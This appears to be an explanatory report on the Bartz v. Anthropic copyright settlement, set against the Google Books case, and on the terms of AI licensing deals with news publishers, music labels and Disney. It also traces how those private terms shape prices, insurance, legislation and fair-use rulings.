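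Anthropic also stated in the agreement that no part of either library was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. Press reports often suggest otherwise. The Associated Press (2026), for example, wrote that Anthropic had used pirated copies to train its Claude chatbot. Anthropic's statement is not a court finding, and it does not cover models that the company trained but never released.

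In return, class members gave up certain claims. The release has limits of three kinds:

- *Works.* It covers only those on the works list.
- *Time.* It covers only conduct before 25 August 2025.
- *Conduct.* It covers the "inputs" to AI, which Alsup described as pirating and copying books up to the point of any output. An author who finds that Claude reproduces passages from a listed book can still sue over that, even if it happened before the cut-off date.

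The settlement also contains no licence, and Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) stressed that Anthropic gets no permission for future training. This matters little while Alsup's ruling stands, because under it Anthropic needs no permission to train on books it has bought and scanned. The lack of a licence would become expensive for the company if a higher court disagreed with him.

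### Alsup's objections to the first version

The parties filed the agreement on 5 September 2025 and went before Alsup three days later. He told them he planned to refuse approval but only postponed the decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025), he feared that lawyers were making a deal behind the scenes that they would force "down the throat of authors". He wanted to know who would be paid when several people owned rights in one book, and who would settle their disputes.

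Alsup sent the parties 34 questions, and they replied with 53 pages of answers and a detailed plan for dividing the money. For most books, the plan offers an optional 50-50 split between author and publisher. Owners of educational works have to state their own shares, because contracts in that field vary too much for a default. If co-owners can't agree, a special master (a neutral person appointed by the court) decides, and nobody can appeal.

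Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September. In his written opinion the following month, he added a sentence to the class definition stating that the class covers only works on the list, so that nobody could accidentally lose a claim over an unlisted book. He also held the authors' lawyers to their promise to collect fees as money reached class members, not as it arrived from Anthropic. He had planned to step down by the end of the year, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case.

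### Final approval and the complaint that $3,000 was too little

The settlement administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential class members and reached owners of 99.5 percent of the listed works. By mid-April 2026, people had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 percent of the list. Only 350 class members made valid and timely requests to opt out, covering 1,802 works. These are strong figures for a class action, but an owner who thinks $3,000 is too low may still claim it because it is better than nothing.

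The court also received 54 objections and comments. On 8 April, Martínez-Olguín (2026) ordered class counsel to put on the public docket those they knew of but had not filed. After a hearing on 14 May, she delayed approval again because she wanted to understand the objections better, according to an Ars Technica report that Currier (2026) reposted in *Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval*.

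She approved the settlement on 20 July in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). About 20 objectors had argued that the sum was too low, most obviously because statutory damages can reach $150,000 a work. She gave several reasons for rejecting this:

- The class could have lost at trial and received nothing, either because the jury found no infringement or because fair use protected Anthropic after all.
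- The Ninth Circuit was considering whether to review the class when the parties settled.
- A verdict of many billions might have been unconstitutional. Courts have warned that statutory damages can violate due process when a very large class collects them all at once.
- Appeals would have delayed any payment by years.

She also compared the $3,000 with the $750 minimum, the most common award in copyright cases. Alsup had made a more dubious comparison at the preliminary hearing, when he said that Anthropic could have bought used copies for $1 each and that damages might have been as low as "$1 or $5 or $10". Those amounts may be a fair estimate of an author's lost sale, but statutory damages cannot be that low, since even an innocent infringer owes at least $200 a work.

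Her reasons show that the class faced a real risk, but she did not put a probability on any part of it. Alsup had called the piracy claim strong, and by the exposure calculation above, even a small chance of a large award would be worth billions on paper. The objectors could reasonably have valued the case at more than $1.5 billion. But a settlement legally has to be only fair and adequate, even if a tougher negotiator could have got more, and class members who valued their claims more highly had been free to opt out.

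Some objectors argued that $1.5 billion is too small to deter a company as valuable as Anthropic. The judge's reasons all concern the class's own risks, so they do not address this objection. Others wanted Anthropic to credit authors in its outputs, set up a licensing scheme, delete its models or stop scanning books for training. The judge replied that these requests went beyond the settlement, which she had no power to rewrite.

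### The cut in lawyers' fees

The judge sets the lawyers' fees. Class counsel first asked for $300 million, or 20 percent of the fund, and later reduced the request to $187.5 million. Courts in the Ninth Circuit often treat 25 percent as a reasonable share, but that share of a very large fund can be a windfall for the lawyers. Judge Martínez-Olguín therefore started from the lodestar, which is the lawyers' hours multiplied by their hourly rates. It came to $27.1 million for about 34,400 hours, including projected future work.

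Judges can multiply the lodestar to reward lawyers for risk and good results. The $187.5 million request implied a multiplier of 6.92, which the judge considered far too high for a case of this size. She allowed 3.75, for a fee of $101.56 million, or nearly 6.8 percent of the fund. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) calculates that this is still about $2,950 an hour. She also held back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for how they distributed the money.

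Her cut left about $86 million more for class members, or roughly $195 for each claimed work. This was the clearest financial benefit of judicial review in the case. The table compares the deal the parties first brought to court with the final one.

| Part of the deal | First version or request | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Total payment | $1.5 billion | Unchanged |
| Release | Past claims only, none about outputs | Unchanged |
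| Works covered | About 500,000, with the list unfinished | 482,460 on a fixed list |
| Division among co-owners | No detailed plan | Optional 50-50 split for most books, with a special master for disputes |
| Lawyers' fees | $300 million, then $187.5 million | $101.56 million, with a tenth held back |
| Award to each class representative | $50,000 | $15,000 |

The judges didn't change the price or the release, which are the terms other AI companies are most likely to study. The changes they did make were real oversight, but they mostly protected class members from their own lawyers and from each other, and didn't address what AI companies may do with books.

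### Appeals and first payments

In August, law firms that had worked on the case without being class counsel filed two notices of appeal. Alsup had decided that such "add-on" firms would get nothing from the fund. Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) reported that the firms challenged only the fee portion of the judgment. On 31 August a class member filed a third appeal, which Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* described as more likely to cause delay. She objected to the fees, the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. Her notice came after the usual deadline, and the court told her to refile it in the proper form.

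Hershberger (2026) reported in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* that Anthropic had paid in $1.05 billion by early September and that class counsel hoped to send the first payments in the first half of November. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) summarises a joint filing of 23 October in which the parties instead expected to pay in the week of 23 November. Setting a date suggests that they no longer thought the third appeal would delay payment.

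The first instalment is $2,203.56 a work, about 70 percent of the total, and covers only works whose owners agree on how to share it. The rest may come sooner than planned. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Anthropic went public in mid-November and must make its last payment into the fund within 30 days of doing so.

The final payment should be about $3,127 per claimed work after fees and costs. Writer Beware quotes this figure from the novelist Courtney Milan, who divided the remaining $1.38 billion by the 440,490 claimed works. Fees and costs reduce the payment per work, but the unclaimed works raise it by about as much. Many authors will receive half of the payment, because a publisher with a contract still in force usually takes the other half.

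### The Google Books settlement

A federal judge in New York had rejected a far more ambitious copyright settlement in 2011. Google had begun scanning library books in 2004 without asking the copyright owners, and showed short extracts in search results. Authors and publishers sued in 2005, and by 2009 they had negotiated a class settlement that covered much more than payment for past scanning.

Google would have paid between $60 and $300 for each book it had already scanned. It could then have kept scanning, sold subscriptions to the whole collection, sold online access to single books and placed advertisements beside their pages. Copyright owners would have received 63 percent of the revenue through a new registry. Google would have needed the owner's permission to use books still in print, but it could have used out-of-print books unless the owner objected. Many owners of out-of-print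 books were impossible to find.

In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2011), Judge Denny Chin found that the agreement "would simply go too far". The lawsuit was about scanning and short extracts, but the settlement would have released claims over selling entire books, which Google had not yet done. Copyright law normally requires users to get permission first, but the settlement would have treated owners' silence as consent. Chin thought Congress should decide what to do about books whose copyright owners could not be found. He worried that Google alone would get the right to sell those books, giving it a near-monopoly. He also worried that the authors who negotiated the deal did not represent academics and foreign writers well. About 6,800 class members had opted out. He suggested that many of the problems would shrink if owners had to opt in.

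The Anthropic settlement avoids almost all of these problems because its scope is narrower. It pays for past copying and grants no rights over future use, so copyright owners who don't respond aren't giving Anthropic permission to do anything new. The release covers little beyond the piracy and copying claims the authors brought. Registration records also made the owners of listed works fairly easy to find.

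Both judges in the Anthropic case had the Google deal in mind. Alsup noted that $3,000 was "an order of magnitude more" than the most Google had offered for a book, and that the court had rejected the Google deal because it released future claims. The Authors Guild, which had negotiated with Google, drew the same contrast in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The lawyers probably kept the release narrow partly to avoid another rejection. They also had a second reason, since authors had little wish to license future training for a one-off payment.

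Chin's decision also poses a problem for Nguyen and Porter's hope that class settlements could create a licensing system for AI. Such a system has to cover future use, but a class settlement is safest when it covers only past conduct. Requiring owners to opt in would solve that problem, but the company would then get licences only from those who opted in.

After the Google settlement failed, the publishers settled separately in 2012 on undisclosed terms, while the authors continued their lawsuit. Chin ruled in 2013 that Google's scanning and extracts were fair use, the appeals court in New York agreed in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. The authors won no damages, and the appeals court's ruling set a precedent that AI companies now cite in their defence.

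### What remains undecided

*Bartz* has produced no such precedent. Lawyers can still quote Alsup's published fair use ruling, but no appeals court has reviewed it. Neither side can appeal it in this case, because the final judgment permanently dismissed the claims. The appeals filed in August concern fees, payments and who belongs in the class, so the appeals court is unlikely to consider whether training is lawful. No jury decided whether Anthropic's downloading was wilful, or how much it owed in damages for each pirated book.

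Other people can still raise those questions against Anthropic. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits, according to Writer Beware. They include the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, whom Martínez-Olguín allowed to leave the class after the deadline. Castells said he had never received the notice, and Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke, said she could not understand the English notice. Most other latecomers had no adequate excuse, and the settlement binds them. One was an entertainment lawyer who had received at least one notice and had asked his publisher about the deal in April.

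## What AI licensing deals contain

Unlike the Anthropic settlement, AI licences rarely become public in full, so outsiders must infer their terms from announcements, company accounts and press reports. A joint announcement is good evidence for the terms it contains, but the companies choose what to include and usually leave out the price. According to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker that listed more than 40 publisher deals by 26 November, most of them lack confirmation from at least one party.

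### Material and permitted uses

A licence defines the material it covers, and copying anything else carries the same legal risk as before. Agence France-Presse gave the French AI company Mistral access to all its text stories in six languages, according to the British trade publication Press Gazette. The coverage of a music licence is harder to define because most songs involve two copyrights, one in the recording and one in the composition. Universal Music Group, the largest record company, licensed both kinds to the music generator Udio in October 2025. But a song's co-writers may have different publishers, so Udio could need several licences for one song.

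The parties also agree what the AI company may do with the material. News publishers sell three main permissions:

- *Training.* The company copies articles to build or improve a model.
- *Retrieval.* When a user asks a question, the company's system looks up relevant articles and gives them to the model as source material.
- *Display.* The user sees a summary, quotation or image from the publisher.

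A company may train on an article once, and the publisher may never see any trace of it. Displaying its content happens every time a user asks a relevant question, and it can replace a visit to the publisher's website. The legal risks also differ, because Judge Alsup's ruling that training on books was fair use did not cover passages that a chatbot repeats to its users.

The table shows some of the news deals on Press Gazette's list.

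| Publisher and AI company | Announced uses | Payment | Basis for the payment terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | Training; summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa | $20 million to $25 million a year | Press report |
| News Corp and Meta, March 2026 | Archive content and retrieval of new material for Meta's AI tools | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Press report |
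| Le Monde and Perplexity, May 2025 | Answers with links; no training | Not stated | None |
| The Washington Post and OpenAI, April 2025 | Summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT | Not stated | None |
| Reach and Amazon, March 2026 | Amazon's Nova model and answers from Alexa | Depends on use; rate not stated | Memo from Reach's chief executive |
| News/Media Alliance members and ProRata, March 2025 | Answers in ProRata's search engine, Gist | Half the revenue from answers that use a publisher's work | Announced terms |

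Le Monde explicitly ruled out training. The Washington Post's announcement described only the display of its content, which is weaker evidence that training is excluded, because the contract could contain permissions that neither company mentioned. Reach's chief executive, Piers North, told staff that the company's content "supports" the Nova model, which could mean training, retrieval or both.

Licensing deals are sometimes deliberately vague about whether they permit training. Smith (2025), in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, notes that some AI developers try to license only "access to" works, to hedge against open legal questions. A developer with such a contract can pay for a convenient feed of articles without conceding that it needs permission to train on them. The publisher could later argue that it never gave that permission. Smith has a side in this dispute, as general counsel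 of the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, but her examples support the point. For instance, the Associated Press and OpenAI announced in 2023 that they would "share access to select news content and technology".

Google's December 2025 agreements with publishers including The Guardian and Der Spiegel probably involve cash and give Google wider display rights, but Press Gazette says they are not licensing deals. Google presented them as extensions of its existing commercial partnerships.

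A display licence often requires **attribution**, meaning that the AI company must credit its sources in a specified way. Perplexity must insert a link each time it uses a Le Monde article in an answer. Under a similar arrangement, it displays pictures from the photo agency Getty Images with credits and links. Attribution is worth money to a publisher only if readers click on the links, and they have less reason to click when the answer summarises the article well.

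### Payment

A **flat fee** gives the publisher a predictable income regardless of how much the AI company uses its work. The largest reported one is OpenAI's deal with News Corp, worth more than $250 million over five years, or at least $50 million a year. Meta would reportedly pay News Corp up to about the same amount each year, so the two companies together could pay it around $100 million a year. OpenAI was reportedly offering other news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year in 2024, but News Corp owns many newspapers, so it may not be getting more per article.

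Licensing fees usually cover several permissions at once. Amazon pays The New York Times one reported sum for both training and display, and outsiders can't tell how much of it is for training. That will matter if a judge uses such deals to estimate the market price of training data.

Under **payment per use**, an AI company pays a publisher more if it uses more of the publisher's content. North said this gave Reach more control over how Amazon used its content and "more visibility". Microsoft is trying to build a marketplace on the same principle. CJR, a journalism magazine, described the planned marketplace as two-sided and said Microsoft's own Copilot assistant would be the first buyer.

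**Revenue sharing** ties the publisher's income to the AI product's revenue. ProRata's 50 percent share is generous, but half of a small search engine's revenue may be less than the flat fee News Corp receives. Perplexity has promised publishers part of its advertising revenue when its answers cite them.

Some AI companies also give publishers technology or project funding. The Guardian can use OpenAI's technology to develop new products, and Axios's three-year deal with OpenAI included funding for four local newsrooms. A publisher that builds its products on an AI company's software may find it harder to end the licence.

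**Equity** gives the licensor a stake in the AI company. We Rave You (2026), a music news site, reported that Universal and Sony's talks with the music generator Suno had stalled in April because the labels wanted equity and higher royalty guarantees. Neither side appears to have confirmed this, but Suno's rising valuation would make equity attractive to the labels. Investors valued the company at $2.45 billion in November 2025 and $5.4 billion in June 2026, so a 1 percent stake would have risen from $24.5 million to $54 million, ignoring any dilution from new shares.

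Universal has already made large gains on its shares in Spotify, Tencent Music and other listed companies. Universal Music Group (2026) reported income of €1.16 billion from revaluing those investments in 2024 and €283 million in 2025. The drop shows that being paid in shares is also risky. A licensor paid this way may also prefer that the AI company pay everyone else less, and it has no simple way to divide a stake among thousands of artists.

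### Length, exclusivity and deletion

Disclosed licences tend to be short, often three to five years. Short terms let both sides renegotiate after the courts have ruled on whether training is fair use. If it is, an AI company might renew only the parts that give it new articles or display rights. If it isn't, the publisher can ask for more.

An exclusive licence would stop a publisher from selling the same permission to a rival AI company. The big news deals don't seem to be exclusive. News Corp has signed with both OpenAI and Meta, and Le Monde with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta. An exclusive deal should bring a higher price, but a publisher with a popular archive can probably earn more by licensing it to several companies.

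Ending a retrieval or display licence is fairly simple because the AI company can disconnect the feed and delete its stored copies. Training is harder to undo because deleting the articles does not remove what a model has learned from them, and retraining a large model is expensive. A well-drafted contract would therefore specify whether the company may keep selling a model after the licence expires. The announcements of the main news deals do not mention such a term, although it may be one of the most valuable.

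Deletion clauses can cover training files or the models themselves. Anthropic agreed to destroy pirated files but kept its models, whereas Suno agreed to withdraw its older models from service. Shutterstock partly avoided the question of what to delete by licensing in stages. It let the video company Synthesia use its library for research, with the possibility of a commercial licence later.

### Audit, indemnity and release

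An **audit clause** lets the licensor inspect the AI company's records. It matters most when payment depends on use, because only the AI company can count how often its system retrieves an article. ProRata, for example, both pays publishers and runs the algorithm that calculates how much each contributed to an answer. The "visibility" that Reach gets from Amazon suggests some form of reporting, but that reporting would not be independent, since Amazon owes the money.

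An **indemnity** is a promise to cover the other side's losses if someone else sues. Suppose a label licenses a recording to an AI company, and a songwriter then sues the AI company, saying the label had no right to license it. The indemnity would determine which company pays. It might also cover the AI company's customers if they are sued over songs or pictures they generate.

The announcements of Universal's deal with Udio and Disney's deal with OpenAI don't mention audit rights or indemnities. The deals may still include them, since both are ordinary parts of commercial contracts and companies seldom put them in press releases.

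If the parties were already in court, they also need a **release**. Universal called its settlement with Udio "compensatory", which implies a payment for past copying as well as the licence. But the announcement did not list the recordings covered, give a cut-off date, or specify whether Universal had given up claims against people who published songs they had made on Udio. Anyone can check these points in the Anthropic agreement, at least as they apply to Anthropic itself.

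### The music deals

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Udio and Suno in June 2024. By September 2025 they had added a claim that Udio illegally copied music from YouTube, and Udio asked the court to dismiss the claim. The labels' lawyers replied on 24 October, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Universal announced its settlement with Udio five days later.

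Universal Music Group and Udio planned to launch a subscription service in 2026, using models trained on "authorized and licensed music" (Universal Music Group, 2025). Until then, Udio could keep running its existing service as a "walled garden", a closed platform where users can play and share songs but not take them elsewhere. Udio also had to introduce fingerprinting, which recognises a recording from its sound, and filtering, which blocks unwanted material. These restrictions applied to Udio's existing customers, who had no part in the negotiations.

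Warner settled with Udio on 19 November. Music Week's *Warner Music Group signs AI licensing agreement with Udio* described a similar licence, covering both recordings and compositions. The following week Warner became the first of the three to settle with Suno. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* quoted the terms from the press release.

| Term | Universal and Udio | Warner and Suno |
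|---|---|---|
| Taking songs off the platform | Not allowed | Paying users only, with a monthly cap and the option to buy more downloads |
| Existing product | Stays available as a closed platform until the new service launches | Suno withdraws its current models when the licensed ones launch |
| Control for artists | No opt-in announced | Opt-in for names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI songs |
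| Past claims | Settled for an undisclosed payment | Settled; no payment announced |
| Other business | None announced | Suno bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner |

The main difference is whether users can download songs. A user who can download a song can also upload it to a streaming service, where it competes with the labels' own recordings. The labels have since cited a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its new daily uploads in July 2026. A closed platform prevents most of that competition, at least from its own users. But musicians who want to use AI in their work need files they can edit and sell. *From Litigation to Deals* (2026), by the law firm Venable, therefore recommends separate permissions for fan play, personal export and professional production.

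Warner's opt-in lets artists decide whether Suno's users can make new songs with their voices or compositions. The announcement does not extend that choice to training on their recordings. Suno could therefore train on an artist's albums even if the artist refuses to let anyone imitate their voice, provided Warner owns the recordings and the contract allows it.

Suno released its first licensed models, called v6, in September 2026. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026) that Suno had built the models from the ground up and would retire the old ones. Brody confirmed the agreements included revenue sharing but would not disclose the terms. Suno was also adding music from BMG and from participating artists at Believe, a distributor that five months earlier had blocked songs made with Suno.

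The new models used licensed Warner music, data from Suno's users, and technical and preference "learnings" from the earlier models. Relying on those learnings weakens the promise to retire the earlier models. If Suno trained them on unlicensed music, as the labels allege, some of the benefit may have passed to v6 even though Suno never copied the recordings again. Universal and Sony make a similar accusation, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). No court has decided whether they are right.

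The accusation is part of a second suit, which the two labels filed on 18 September. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) explains that the first suit covered only 560 recordings, as examples. The labels then got access to Suno's training data and identified far more, but Judge Dennis Saylor refused to add them to the original case. The new suit lists 60,202. Statutory damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work, so the maximum would rise from $84 million to about $9 billion, more than investors think Suno is worth. The minimum would be about $45 million, and either figure could fall if the court counts an album as one work.

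Suno has asked Judge Saylor to pause the second case until he decides in the first whether its training was fair use. That decision may be some time away, because the main motions are not due until 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

Of the three major record labels, Warner has settled with both Suno and Udio, Universal with only Udio, and Sony with neither. Sony was still suing both companies in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports a second Sony suit in New York, presumably against Udio. Suno also faces suits from other rightsholders, including the music publisher Round Hill.

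Universal and Udio's joint service was still in development in September, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). In July, Udio adopted digital rights management, software that restricts how users can play or copy a file, as Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reported. In September, Universal also announced a licence with the audio company ElevenLabs for a remix service that will use only music by artists who opt in.

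The amounts of these settlements are still secret, but Universal's accounts give a rough upper limit for one of them. Universal reported a "compensatory payment" from an unnamed AI music platform, almost certainly Udio, in the last quarter of 2025. It counted the payment as licence and other income from recorded music, which came to €516 million. Excluding one-off settlements from the year before, this income grew by 26.8 percent at constant exchange rates, or about €109 million. Universal attributed the growth partly to strong income from live events in Japan, so the payment was probably well below €109 million. Universal also reported €45 million from a confidential legal matter, but put it in a different category and did not connect it with AI.

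Warner's forecasts are similarly general. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue* reported that Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, expected AI licences to "contribute materially" to growth in the financial year that began in October 2026. His forecast covers the deals with Suno, Udio and two other companies together, so even a strong result would not show what any one of them pays.

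### Disney and OpenAI

The most prominent film licence lasted about three months. On 11 December 2025 Disney announced a three-year agreement that would let users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. The agreement also covered costumes, props and vehicles, and it extended to images made in ChatGPT. It excluded actors' faces and voices, so a user could put Darth Vader in a video but could not give him James Earl Jones's voice.

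Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies that want to avoid infringing on copyrighted characters must either "aggressively filter" prompts and outputs or make deals with the owners. He called licensing "much more of a win-win". Disney's agreement also let it show selected Sora videos on its streaming service, which gave it a supply of cheap new material.

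The payment terms were unusual because much of the money was to go from the licensor, Disney, to the AI company, OpenAI. Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become a major customer for its software. In return, it would get shares and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares on set terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI would pay for the characters entirely in warrants. Disney had announced the investment and the warrants, but not that the warrants replaced a cash licence fee.

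On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership. The three-year term had given Disney little protection against OpenAI dropping the product. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever owed Disney any warrants, because the December agreement still depended on final contracts and approval by both boards.

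## How private terms become rules for companies that did not sign

Disney and OpenAI could drop their licence without asking anyone else, and no other studio or AI company had rights or duties under it. But a private agreement can still affect outsiders in four ways. Later negotiators can use its price as a starting point. Investors, insurers and customers can insist that other companies sign similar agreements. Legislators can copy its terms into a statute. And a copyright owner can show it to a judge as evidence that AI companies normally pay for such material. This last way has the most evidence behind it, and it means that a company can lose a lawsuit partly because its more cautious rivals bought licences.

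### Prices in later negotiations

People bargaining over something with no settled value look for a comparable deal. Judge Alsup did so when he compared the Anthropic settlement with Google's failed one. News Corp's licences may be another example, since Meta's reported price is close to what OpenAI had already agreed to pay. Meta's price may have followed OpenAI's, or the archive may be worth about that much to both companies.

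A contract can also carry terms from one deal to another automatically. Under a most-favoured-nation clause, one party gets any better terms that the other later gives someone else, so one generous deal can make earlier ones more expensive. Such clauses are common in the music business, but no major AI licence is publicly known to contain one.

The $3,000 per-work figure is the obvious candidate for a benchmark because it is large, public and easy to multiply. CEPA called the Anthropic case a "template" for AI companies and asked whether such settlements would become the "de facto standard". *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) says that later court filings already cite the figure in calculating damages, but it doesn't name any of those filings, so it is weak evidence.

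Plaintiffs in at least one later suit criticized the $3,000 figure as too low. The journalist John Carreyrou and several other authors, who sued six AI companies in December 2025, complained that it was only 2 percent of the $150,000 statutory maximum. The following month, music publishers sued Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs and put the possible damages at over $3 billion, based on the same maximum for each song. At $3,000 a song, their claim would come to about $60 million.

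Settlements would be a better test than complaints, since plaintiffs nearly always ask for more than they expect to get. But the record labels have kept their settlement amounts secret, and no other AI company is publicly known to have settled at about $3,000 a work.

Other plaintiffs copied the authors' legal strategy. Bloomberg Law reported in August 2025 that music publishers already suing Anthropic had asked to add a piracy claim, which the company called a "bait and switch", and that authors suing OpenAI were trying to preserve a similar claim. The publishers made their request on 11 August, two weeks before Anthropic signed its term sheet, so they were following Alsup's public rulings, and the private settlement price can't have influenced them.

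The $3,000 figure is also hard to apply elsewhere. Anthropic paid it to end claims over pirated, registered books when a trial was close. At that rate, the 10.8 million works in the OpenAI case would come to $32.4 billion, but many of them are news articles, which sell for far less than books. An offer that HarperCollins made to some of its authors in late 2024 is a better guide to the price of training. An AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 for permission to train on a nonfiction book for three years, with author and publisher each taking half. Anthropic's payment did not buy permission for future use.

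Evidence law also limits how the $3,000 figure can be used in court. Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops a party from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim is valid or how much it is worth, and many courts apply the rule to settlements with other parties. The New York Times would therefore have trouble telling a jury what Anthropic paid in order to show what OpenAI owes. Rule 408 doesn't cover a licence that didn't settle a dispute. It also doesn't stop lawyers from raising the $3,000 in private talks, or a judge from considering it when reviewing another class settlement, and it will probably matter most in those two settings.

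### Investors, insurers and customers

Business customers have pressed AI companies for legal protection, but not necessarily for licensed training data. In June 2023 Adobe promised to cover some customers' legal costs if someone sued over images from its Firefly generator, which it said it had trained on licensed and public-domain pictures. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI made similar promises within about five months, without first licensing most of their training data. Customers mainly wanted someone else to carry the risk, and the AI companies could offer that without changing how they trained their models.

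Distributors may have more influence. The distributor Believe first blocked Suno's songs and later let artists license music to Suno's new models. This fits the idea that a business partner can push an AI company towards licences, but Suno had already promised Warner that it would build licensed models.

Investors have been more relaxed about licensing. Suno's valuation more than doubled while Universal and Sony were still suing it. The Warner deal may have reassured investors, but they evidently didn't require licences from all three major labels.

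Documentary film is the clearest case of insurers setting copyright practice. Broadcasters and distributors generally won't take a film without insurance against copyright claims, and for years insurers expected filmmakers to license nearly everything on screen, including a few seconds of a television playing in the background. This made licensing a rule for filmmakers who had signed nothing, and many paid or cut the scene even when fair use probably covered it. In 2005, filmmakers' organisations published a statement of what they considered fair use. Although it had no legal force, it led the main US insurers to accept fair use claims within about two years.

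AI insurance has so far moved toward excluding risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that uses them has no reason to tell its customers how to reduce the risks it excludes.

### Legislators

Congress has turned a private copyright deal into law before. In 1990 songwriters and music publishers sued Sony over digital tape recorders, which made near-perfect copies. They settled the next year, and the electronics and music industries then backed legislation together. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 made every company that sold such recorders in the United States pay a royalty and build in a limit on copying, including companies that had taken no part in the lawsuit.

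Nothing similar has happened with AI training. *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, from Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that favours broad fair use, describes three bills before Congress. The COPIED Act would bar AI companies from training without permission on works that carry information about their origin. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a company to find out what it trained on, and the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would require AI companies to get owners' consent. As described there, none of the bills sets a price or borrows a term from a published deal.

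The bills would instead give owners a stronger bargaining position. A witness at a 2024 Senate hearing said that if Congress declared that AI training was not fair use, "the free market will take care of the rest". Private terms would then spread because of a statute, the reverse of what happened with the 1992 act. State attorneys general have a more direct tool, the industry-adoption clause, which changes a company's duties or payments if its rivals accept similar rules.

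### The circle in the fourth factor

The fourth fair use factor, market harm, becomes circular when the only harm is a lost licence fee, because the judge is trying to decide whether the copier should have paid that fee. If every unpaid fee counted as harm, the factor would favour the owner in every case.

The leading decision is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. A Texaco scientist had photocopied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*, mostly to keep in his files, and the publishers sued. The publishers sold few single articles, so they had lost few sales to the copying. But companies could buy photocopying licences through the Copyright Clearance Center, which publishers had helped set up in the 1970s. The majority counted the lost licence fees as harm to the publishers and ruled that the copying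 was not fair use.

The judges knew the argument could be circular. They counted only revenue from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", and said the existence of a way to pay should not decide the question by itself. They reasoned that copying without paying is easier to excuse when there is no convenient way to pay. Judge Dennis Jacobs, who dissented, thought the argument was still circular because the photocopying market would not develop unless courts rejected Texaco's defence, yet the court was rejecting the defence because of harm to that market.

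Texaco asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, which is the main precedent on licensing markets, but settled in 1995 while its request was pending. It paid a seven-figure sum and agreed to buy licences from the clearinghouse.

The majority said little about why companies had bought the earlier licences. Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, argued that many users pay out of caution, even when the law might not require it. Fair use is hard to predict and the penalties are severe, so a licence is often the sensible choice. Courts then treat those purchases as evidence of a market, and the owner's rights gradually grow to cover the use, a process Gibson called "rights accretion".

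Suppose a publisher owns 10,000 separately registered crossword puzzles, and several software companies want to train a program on them.

1. Each company's lawyers think it would have a 20 percent chance of losing a lawsuit. The minimum award is $750 a puzzle, or $7.5 million, and a defence costs $1 million. A company that expects to be sued would therefore pay up to $2.5 million for a licence (20 percent of $7.5 million, plus $1 million).
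2. The publisher asks for $100,000. Four companies pay, although all four think they would probably win in court.
3. A fifth company trains without paying, and the publisher sues. It shows the judge four signed contracts and says it has lost a $100,000 fee. Before anyone bought a licence, it could not have shown a loss of this kind.
4. Lawyers following the case now put the chance of losing at 40 percent. The most a new company would pay rises to $4 million, so the publisher can raise its price. It can also start selling licences for something nearby, such as quoting single clues in a review.

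Nobody in the example misread the law or behaved unreasonably. The odds changed before the judge ruled and without any action by Congress. Gibson stressed in *Rights Accretion Redux* (2020) that rights can expand this way even if no case reaches a court, whereas most accounts attribute copyright's growth to lobbying.

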